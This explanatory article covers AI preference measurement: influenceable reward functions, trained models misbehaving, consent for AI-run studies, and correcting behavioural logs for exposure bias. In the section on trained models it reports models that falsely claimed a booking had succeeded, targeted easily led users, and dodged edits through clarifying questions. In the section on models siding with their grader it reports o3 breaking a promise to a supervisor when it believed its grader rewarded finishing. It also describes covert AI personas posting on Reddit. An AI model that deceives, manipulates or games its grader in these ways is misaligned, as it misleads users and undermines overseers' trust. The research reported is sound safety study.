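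But the designers had to decide that the mother's answer should count. A different default would have given a different "right" career, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to prefer. The designers would also need to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle the rules beforehand. That is a serious drawback, because people usually discover a study's flaws after it has started.

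In a preference study, an AI system also cannot observe what a resident would have said without the interview, which is Y(0) in the measurement effect. If the system claims to know this answer for a particular resident, it is guessing.

### When the preference itself moves

In the career example, asking a parent affects what the child concludes but doesn't change what the parent wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can also change what the person wants. Its model includes, at each step, the state of the world, s, and the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may judge the same action differently after the system has influenced them.

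Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, and rates the first exposure at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, the total over H steps is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The system breaks even over two steps, gains 100 over three, and gains 800 over ten. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks and other engagement from users whose tastes are changing.

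Judging everything by the preferences Bob started with protects him if he initially disliked conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep him one, and steer him back if he begins to change his mind. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will say he wants more of the same. The city would have a similar problem if it interviewed residents once and let an AI system run the roads for ten years based on the results.

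A person's preferences can change even if the system keeps serving the initial ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, so the system encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and comes to hate the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

### Shorter planning horizons

One way to reduce the incentive is to shorten the system's horizon, which is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. In the conspiracy example, a system with a horizon of one would leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon helps in two ways. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if its training only covers five, and influence that lowers reward at first may not have time to make up the loss. They also prove that, in a simplified model where a person's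 preferences can change only once, influence becomes the best policy at a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average reward at all.

But a system with a short horizon ignores delayed harm. Clickbait gets a high rating at first but later makes people trust their recommendations less. A system with a horizon of one chooses it every time, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons. An AI interviewer scored after each reply could have the same problem, because agreeing with people is rewarded immediately and the damage to the data appears only when someone analyses it.

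### Eight objectives and their problems

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system whose actions can change people's preferences.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by changing people so that they rate later actions higher |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
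| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Preferences can get locked in, or change anyway |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on improving on that course, and some bad influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step only | Delayed harm goes unnoticed |
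| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. In Bob's case, it removes even the initial loss of 100, because Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted. A researcher uses something close to this objective when they ask participants at the end of an interview whether it was worthwhile and train the interviewer on the answers.

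Carroll and colleagues proposed a rule called unambiguous desirability, which allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. The original Bob objects to being converted, so the system is not allowed to convert him. The rule would allow a tutor whose help both the beginner and the later expert would welcome. But in many of the examples, some version of the person objects to anything the system could do, so it has to do nothing.

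These results show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The examples are tiny, and in them the designers know exactly how preferences change and what would happen if the system did nothing. Real designers know much less, which probably makes their position worse. However, all eight objectives are for systems that act on people's behalf. A system that only estimates what people want doesn't need to maximise anyone's satisfaction, so its designers can avoid much of this dilemma.

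### What trained models have done

An incentive in a mathematical model doesn't prove that a real system will learn to act on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The models learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes they tried to put the user off the trip instead, which would make the failed booking irrelevant. For example, they asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

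When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped but the discouragement became more common. In a separate therapy-like task, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy mostly failed to detect the change.

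Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often real people would reward it. But the results do suggest that a developer can't rely on the average user's feedback to keep a model honest. This is also a concern for anyone who trains an AI interviewer on participants' ratings, because twenty minutes of conversation gives it plenty of clues about who is easily led.

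In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. In a live experiment with at least a million prompts for each version, giving predicted hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and strong optimisation could produce a model that kept ending chats with "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment shows that a model can get much more approval partly by changing its tone, but it didn't test whether anyone's preferences had changed.

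Approval can also influence a model after training, because even a developer who never trains on approval can release whichever version people like best. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts, along with other checks, to decide which new models to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where such a decision went wrong. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

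A clear real case of a model asking questions for the sake of reward comes from programming. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses. At one point the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful, so each one could look reasonable. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward. An interview study might have no measure that shows the problem as obviously as the number of edits did.

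### Models that side with their grader

Rewarding a system for the right result doesn't guarantee that it learns to pursue that result. It may instead learn to pursue whatever its scoring process seems to reward. As long as that process rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the system's behavior which goal it learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate a model's pursuit of reward from its pursuit of what its developer wants. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain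 editing tool, although completing the task meant breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believes about its grader. Across a wider set of 14 coding tests on harmless matters such as quotation mark style, the grader's influence also grew over training on average, though the trend was weak or unclear in some tests. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved.

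Højmark and colleagues studied coding tasks, so the 87% is not a forecast for interviewers. It still makes good behaviour in a trial less reassuring. An interviewer may ask balanced questions because it has learned that its grader checks for balance, and behave differently when it believes the grader cares about something else. Simply telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may realise that it is being tested. In one transcript that the researchers selected, a model reasoned that graders would reward siding with users, and did so.

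Researchers still can't predict well when training will turn an incentive into a habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Until such measurements are routine, removing the incentive is safer than hoping a model won't learn to act on it.

### Separating measurement from action

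The most direct way to remove this incentive is to have one AI system interview residents and report what they want, and another design the scheme. The designer can't choose the questions or see the interviews while they are under way. The city also must not train the interviewer on how popular the scheme turns out to be, or choose between versions of the interviewer on that basis, because either would reward it for making people easier to please.

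Separation also limits how the planning system can use personal knowledge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that understands someone's values and emotional weak points could use them to write persuasive messages and gradually shift that person's wishes in a profitable direction. A planning system that receives only group results has much less information about any one person to use in this way.

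The planning system may still gain by changing what residents want, through the schemes it proposes and how it presents them. Those changes will show up in the next round of interviews, and if the city retrains its systems on the results, the influence can build up. Separating the system that learns preferences from the one that acts on them also isn't practical everywhere. A personal assistant has to do both in the same conversation, so its developers still face the choice Carroll and colleagues describe between risky influence and excessive caution.

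### Rewarding accuracy

To improve the interviewer, its developer still needs a way to score it. Approval and engagement are bad choices for the reasons above. Accuracy is better, but how well it works depends on whom the interviewer has to be accurate about.

Suppose the developer scores the interviewer on how well it predicts interviewees' later answers. If 60% of them will support the charge and the interviewer gives each person a 60% chance of doing so, its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If its questions push support up to 95% and it predicts 95%, the error falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Pushing support down to 5% and predicting 5% would reduce the error by the same amount, because either change makes people's answers more alike and so easier to predict. An accuracy score can therefore encourage steering even when the interviewer gains nothing from any particular result.

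A better method is to score the interviewer on how well it predicts the answers of people it never meets. The city could set aside a random group of residents, have someone else give them a short fixed questionnaire, and compare their average answers with the interviewer's prediction. The interviewer's questions can't change those answers unless the people it interviews influence residents in the group. The group's answers are a practical version of the envelope that someone would have filled in if the agent had stayed off.

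The score is then only as reliable as the questionnaire, and an interviewer that has learned to match the questionnaire will reproduce its faults. If the wording draws answers from people who have no opinion, for example, the interviewer will learn to predict those answers. Explanations are also much harder to score than forecasts. The city can check a forecast that 58% will support the charge, but it has no similar way to check a claim that people oppose the charge because they distrust the council.

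### Fixing the questions in advance

Researchers can prevent a system from steering through its choice of questions by writing the questions before the study starts. They can also set in advance the rules for turning answers into conclusions and for deciding when to stop. These rules matter as much as the wording of the questions, because a system that can end an interview whenever the estimate is convenient can bias the result even with neutral questions.

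This moves the choice to the people who write the questionnaire, who may also have a favourite result. Publishing the questions and rules beforehand lets others object to them, but doesn't make them neutral. Fixed questions also can't reveal reasons nobody thought to ask about, such as night shifts.

As a compromise, researchers can fix the opening question and a list of permitted follow-ups, then choose each resident's follow-up at random. The random assignment provides the comparison that the earlier check requires. The interviewer can ask whatever it likes at the end, as long as the researchers use those answers only to find new ideas, not to estimate support. If something important comes up, they can put it to a new sample as a fixed question.

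### Influence nobody intended

Even if the city follows all of these rules, the interviews may change people, because an uninfluenceable learning process only prevents the system's actions from affecting its conclusion. The agent in the envelope example can still write its own note, but it has nothing to gain from doing so.

Survey questions can change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that after people choose between options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A survey that makes undecided residents pick between a charge and a parking levy could therefore leave some of them favoring an option they picked almost by accident. This could happen even if the interviewer's score didn't depend on which one they picked.

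Removing the incentive stops training from finding and strengthening ways to influence people's answers, so any remaining influence should usually be smaller and less targeted. But it won't necessarily cancel out if one model conducts every interview. That model may have learned to sound sympathetic when people mention money and businesslike when they mention air pollution, even though it gets no reward for doing so.

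## Telling people they are being studied

Residents who talk to an AI interviewer usually know they are in a study, and this can affect what they say even if the system has no incentive to steer them. The city could avoid this by keeping the study secret. Its AI system could join a neighbourhood forum under an invented name, bring up the driving charge and record the replies. The residents would talk much as they usually do, but none would have agreed to take part, and many would be angry if they found out.

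People react least to observation when they don't know about it, but then they haven't consented to it either. Secrecy stops people from adjusting to an audience or to a guess about the study's purpose, but a conversation can still change their minds. A disguised AI system that reminds a woman of her brother's night shift may lower her support for the charge as much as an interviewer who got her consent and said the same thing.

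### Giving up money to train an AI

A notice can change behaviour without revealing what the researchers hope to find. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though they lose money by doing so. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than those who were told nothing about training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

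*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, describes two such experiments. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, supposedly from an AI in half the rounds and from other people in the rest. The training group saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". In the first experiment, this group expected to face the AI in a later session with higher stakes, so they had a selfish reason to teach it to be generous. In the second, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to face it themselves.

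The published test statistics imply that the notice raised rejections of unfair offers by about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. But rejecting an offer cost participants little, because they received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

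The 2024 experiments also tested whether people were reacting to the feeling of being watched. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon. Participants then played again two or three days later, after the researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session, which took about five minutes, still rejected more unfair offers.

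That is hard to explain as report bias, because participants no longer had a reason to adjust their answers. It doesn't prove that their preferences had changed, since they may just have repeated what they remembered doing. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that the experiment may only have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers.

If a city tells residents that their answers will train the system that sets the charge, they may answer according to how they think such a system should behave. Those answers could be useful for designing the system, but they might not reliably predict how residents will vote or drive. Similarly, Treiman told GovTech that people who know they are training a self-driving car may drive unusually carefully, and the car may then be dangerous in a city where other drivers run yellow lights.

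### Who reads the notice

The team has since repeated the result. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three experiments in which the AI was learning how to respond to proposals that participants would make later. Accepting low offers would have earned participants more money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which makes a selfish strategy an unlikely explanation.

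In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) then let participants choose whether to read about the training. Most agreed to train the AI, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Making the notice longer didn't change how long people spent reading or how they played. Since participants chose whether to read, part of the difference between readers and non-readers may come from the kind of person who reads notices.

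If a notice changes people's answers, researchers who care only about undisturbed data have an incentive to write one that nobody reads, which would defeat the point of asking for consent. Suppose the notice shifts support for the driving charge by 5 points among people who read it and has no effect on anyone else. Average support then moves by 1 point if 20% of people read it, and by 5 points if everyone does. It would be better to write two honest notices, assign each person one at random, and get people to read them. Any difference in answers between the two groups would show how much the wording matters, though not the effect of having a notice at all.

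These experiments all come from one team and one game, but other researchers have found similar behaviour elsewhere. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom-built music player. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But those who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests that they were trying to get better songs.

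Notices can also affect who supplies data. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied photographers on the image site Unsplash after it released some of their pictures as a dataset for AI. Photographers with pictures in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new work more slowly.

### Knowing that the other party is an AI

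People may also answer an AI differently because of what they think it values. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies. In one, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody had mentioned an assessment, 5.60 when participants thought a human would assess them, and 5.85 when they thought an AI would. Many assumed that an AI values analysis over intuition. After writing down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, people described themselves as less analytical than those facing a human assessor.

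In most of these studies, participants were applying for something, so they had a reason to impress. An interviewer with no job to offer should have a smaller effect, especially if it makes clear that it isn't scoring anyone. Residents may still give an AI tidy reasons about traffic and pollution without mentioning that they simply hate the idea of the charge.

A label that says "AI" probably adds little when people already know what they are talking to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% to 99% of people recognised that they had talked to an AI. The AI moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. A label that also disclosed the AI's persuasive purpose roughly halved the effect. The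 experiment measured persuasion, not honesty, so it doesn't rule out the kind of self-presentation Goergen and colleagues found.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw for a week, without telling them. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative words, and the share of positive words they wrote fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

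The researchers argued in their paper that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they signed up. Journalists then found that Facebook had added research to the policy's list of data uses four months after the experiment. Many users were furious that the company had tried to alter their moods, and critics asked what might have happened to people who were already depressed. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, said its ethics board hadn't needed to review the experiment because Facebook had run it independently.

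Kramer apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. The journal didn't retract the paper, but it published an expression of concern that participants may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. Facebook later introduced stricter internal review of its research.

### AI comments on Reddit

A more recent case is closer to the disguised AI system on the neighbourhood forum. Researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The study ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* by the programmer Willison (2025). The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700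 comments in a forum of 3.8 million members. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, feared that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. If she is right, secrecy reduced reactivity in this study but will increase it in later ones, because members who suspect that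 anyone might be a bot will talk differently.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it refused to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, the university said it was investigating and the results would not be published, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

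The forum's moderators accepted some research without individual consent. They told Retraction Watch that they objected to the manipulation of members but were happy to provide data to researchers who asked beforehand. They also contrasted the Zurich study with one by OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without posting anything.

That distinction seems sensible for preference research, because a disguised interviewer both deceives people and influences them. But some unannounced experiments are much milder. Goergen and colleagues posted two versions of a job advertisement for a real event, one mentioning an AI assessor and the other a human one. Their university's ethics board approved the study although the applicants hadn't explicitly consented.

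### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule for federally funded research on people is the Common Rule. It normally requires researchers to tell participants that they are in a study and can refuse, and to explain the study's purpose, procedures and risks. Private companies that conduct and fund their own research generally fall outside it, as Facebook did.

Many preference studies are exempt from most of these requirements. One exemption covers surveys and interviews if researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, or if disclosure couldn't reasonably harm the participants. Another covers brief, harmless experiments on adults who have agreed to take part. Researchers can deceive people under that exemption only if they have agreed beforehand to be misled about, or kept unaware of, the study's nature or purpose. A third exemption covers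 some research on existing records.

For studies that aren't exempt, an ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants more information afterwards. A study of unguarded behaviour may meet the practicability condition because telling people about it first could change how they act. The likelihood that people would refuse is a reason to ask them, so it shouldn't count towards meeting that condition.

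Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who collects personal data from people must tell them at the time what it will be used for. Researchers therefore can't pretend that an interview has some other purpose, though they don't have to reveal their hypothesis. The legal basis for using the data doesn't have to be consent, and universities often rely on their public task instead. Political opinions, which could include views on a driving charge, have extra protection. Researchers who get data from someone else may not have to inform each person if doing so would seriously impair the research, but they must then protect people's interests in other ways.

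Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people are told by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice, must generally inform the people concerned. Article 50 doesn't require an interviewer to explain what a study is about, and it doesn't apply to an AI system that only reads logs, because people don't interact with it directly.

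The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A university might argue that its interviewer qualifies, but a city that uses a commercial chatbot to plan a road charge probably couldn't.

### Telling people part of the truth

One compromise is to ask for general consent and withhold the hypothesis. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on manipulation, participants agreed to discuss a fictional everyday situation with an AI assistant. The researchers promised in the consent form to explain more at the end. Afterwards, they revealed the assistant's hidden incentive, asked participants how wrong it was, and told them the full purpose. Withholding the hypothesis prevents people from reacting to it, unless they guess it, but they still know that they are in a study. It also deprives them of information that might have made them refuse. Researchers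 can reduce this problem by telling people that they are withholding part of the purpose, although this may make people suspicious.

Another option is to tell people nothing until the study is over. That removes any reaction to being observed, but people can't refuse to take part. They should at least be able to have their data deleted, even though the sample becomes less representative if those who object most strongly withdraw. An explanation afterwards can also correct false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had ruled the research exempt, but the researchers still obtained consent, warned people beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected the claims before participants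 left. Explanations can change people too, so any follow-up survey will measure the combined effect of the study and the explanation.

People can also agree to research on their logs long before it happens. After months of ordinary use they may rarely think about it, so most of the reaction to being observed should wear off. But if they have forgotten the agreement, they can't easily withdraw from it, and they may never have imagined the study that uses their data. Facebook's appeal to its data use policy shows how weak such consent can be. Reminders make the consent more meaningful but also make people aware again that they are being observed. The city could instead ask drivers for permission to study last year's toll records. The request can't have affected trips already made, although drivers who refuse may differ from those who agree.

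A neutral statement of purpose withholds the least from participants. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) includes a consent form that invites people to a study about "preferences regarding AI system behavior", states that they will answer ten scenarios twice in 10 to 14 minutes, and lists the personal information that the researchers collect. The description doesn't suggest which answers the researchers want. Participants still know they are being studied, and the topic alone may get them thinking about how AI should behave. A neutral statement should still disclose any important use of the data. If the answers will train an AI system, participants have a strong claim to know, even though Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that knowing may change their answers.

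Longer consent forms aren't necessarily more informative. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants read sixteen consent statements on matters such as recording, reuse of their data and a one-month period for withdrawal. Each statement may matter to somebody, but people often agree to such lists without taking them in. In the driving charge study, the city could start by explaining in a few sentences that an AI is asking the questions on its behalf, that the study is about how residents travel and what they want from transport policy, who will see the answers, and what decisions the answers may affect. The rest could go on a page that people can consult at any time. The city needn't mention that it is testing whether talk of night shifts lowers support.

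### Anthropic's interview terms

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, interviews Claude users with a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. In its terms for sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic tells participants that it collects their answers, account data and details such as the time of the session. It may publish summaries. Depending on choices participants make during the session, it may also publish answers without identifying details or share data with outside researchers and journalists. Staff who need the data can see it, and a safety team may review flagged sessions.

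The company may also use the answers for "research and improvements". The article doesn't say whether that includes training a model, the kind of use that changed how people played the ultimatum game. Even without training, a user who expects her answers to improve the product may describe the product she wants instead of how she uses the current one.

Anthropic may combine interviews with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude, and compare the answers of people who take part more than once. This could reveal differences between what people say and what they do without further questions. But participants who read the terms know about the comparison, so they may be less likely to exaggerate how much they use Claude for work, and also less willing to talk about uses that embarrass them.

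## Reading preferences from behavioural logs

Reading existing logs can't change the choices they record. The city's journey planner, an app that suggests routes, already logs every trip residents look up and every route they pick.

A travel app influences the choices it records. If it puts driving at the top of the screen and hides the night bus behind a "more options" button, residents will appear from the log to prefer driving. People choose from what a system shows them, so a record of their choices partly reflects how the system presented the options, which is called exposure bias. The app may also change what people like, if months of seeing driving routes make driving feel like the normal way to get around. Researchers can often correct statistically for the options people had when they chose, but they can't correct in the same way for changes in taste caused by earlier options.

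### Correcting for what people saw

Suppose a music service suggests either jazz or folk each time someone opens its home page. Over 1,000 visits, it suggests jazz 900 times and gets 180 clicks, and it suggests folk 100 times and gets 30. Jazz gets more clicks because the service suggests it nine times as often, but people click on only 20% of the jazz suggestions, compared with 30% of the folk suggestions.

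Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the system showing some items more often than others. An item's propensity is the probability that the system shows it on a given visit, for example 0.9 for jazz and 0.1 for folk. The researcher divides each click by the item's propensity, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of visits.

| | Jazz | Folk |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 180 | 30 |
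| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clicks ÷ propensity | 200 | 300 |
| Divided by 1,000 visits | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A folk click counts as ten because the service suggested folk on only one visit in ten. Take a visitor who would click on folk whenever it appeared. With a probability of 0.1 her visit adds 1/0.1, or 10, to the total, and otherwise it adds nothing. On average it adds 1, which is what it would add if the service always suggested folk. In general, the estimate is

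(1/N) × Σ Y/P

where N is the number of visits, Y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and P is the propensity. The sum runs over the visits on which the service showed the item.

In this example, dividing clicks by showings would have given the same two rates. The weights are needed when the service shows folk mainly to people it predicts will like folk. Suppose half the visits come from people who have played folk before, and the service shows folk on 15% of those visits and 5% of the rest.

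| Visits | Propensity of folk | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 by people who have played folk | 0.15 | 75 | 27 | 180 |
| 500 by everyone else | 0.05 | 25 | 3 | 60 |

The simple click rate is still 30%, but three quarters of the showings went to people with a known taste for folk. The weighted rate is 240/1,000, or 24%. If jazz gets 20% in both groups, weighting shrinks folk's lead from ten points to four. That lead is also fragile, because each click in the second row counts as 20. If that row had one click instead of three, folk and jazz would be tied.

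Survey statisticians used such weights long before recommender systems existed. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied them to the data that companies use to train recommenders, treating a recommendation like a drug that a doctor gives to some patients and not others. To test the method, they took a set of film ratings and filled in the missing ones with a model, which gave them a complete set of "true" ratings to compare against. They then gave the method only 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, since people mostly rate films they like.

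Using these ratings, they compared two sets of predictions. One gave five stars to many films whose true rating was one, and the other gave five stars to the same number of films whose true rating was four. The first set's true average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. Weighting the ratings gave almost exactly the true errors.

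### What the weights require

The method works only if every item has some chance of appearing. If the service never suggests folk to a certain kind of listener, there are no clicks to weight. Many systems show whatever they score highest, which gives each item a propensity of 0 or 1.

Researchers also need to know the propensities. A company can record them at the time, but outsiders usually have to estimate them, and a bad estimate can reverse the result. If a researcher believed that folk had a propensity of 0.2 in the first example, its 30 clicks would count as 150 and jazz would win. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes estimating propensities for exposure bias as an open problem. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), another survey, says that the method is easy to apply but the weighted estimates can vary widely. Schnabel's group found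 that it can help to set very small propensities a little too high, which introduces some bias but keeps a few rare clicks from dominating the estimate.

Rough estimates can still help. Schnabel and colleagues used estimated propensities on two real datasets in which people rated some items they chose and some that researchers picked at random. For songs on Yahoo, weighting cut the squared error in predicting the random ratings by almost half, from 1.891 to 0.989. For coats in a mock online shop, it cut the error by only 9%. The gain may have been smaller partly because the coat estimates used none of the random ratings, whereas the Yahoo estimates used a small sample of them.

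What counts as showing someone an item isn't always obvious, either. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky. How often users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on its position in the feed. If jazz usually comes first and folk tenth, a log that records both as "shown" exaggerates folk's exposure. The researcher needs the probability that a person saw the item, which depends on rank, screen size and how far people scroll.

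It's also impossible to tell from a click alone whether the suggestion made any difference. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) weights the visits with and without a recommendation, then subtracts one rate from the other. Suppose people play folk on 30% of visits when the service suggests it, and search for it on 25% of visits when it doesn't. For jazz, the rates are 20% and 5%. The suggestion then adds five percentage points for folk and fifteen for jazz. A company that wants more listening should suggest jazz, but someone who wants to know what people like should pay more attention to the searches, because people made them without a prompt.

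### Tastes that earlier exposure has changed

The weighted rates of 0.20 and 0.30 describe the listeners as they are now, after using the service. Some of them may have come to enjoy jazz after a year of hearing mostly that. Perhaps only 12% would have clicked on jazz without that year. Weighting can't recover this figure, because every visit in the log comes from someone who has already had the year of jazz.

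A field experiment on the social network X shows that such effects can last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations and led them to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on their views or on whom they followed.

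One explanation is that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to, so those accounts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that the two groups differed in other ways, since people had chosen their original settings. But a researcher who turned off a recommender for a month to get an unbiased log should worry that the month's choices would still reflect habits, subscriptions and opinions the recommender had helped to form.

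These effects can also build up across a market. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated online shoppers with a recommender that was regularly retrained on their purchases. Each shopper's purchases became more varied, while purchases overall became concentrated on fewer items. This result depends on the rules for the simulated shoppers, whose choices partly followed popularity. Still, an analyst with only the final purchase log could easily mistake the concentration for a taste that people had always shared.

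### Collecting better logs

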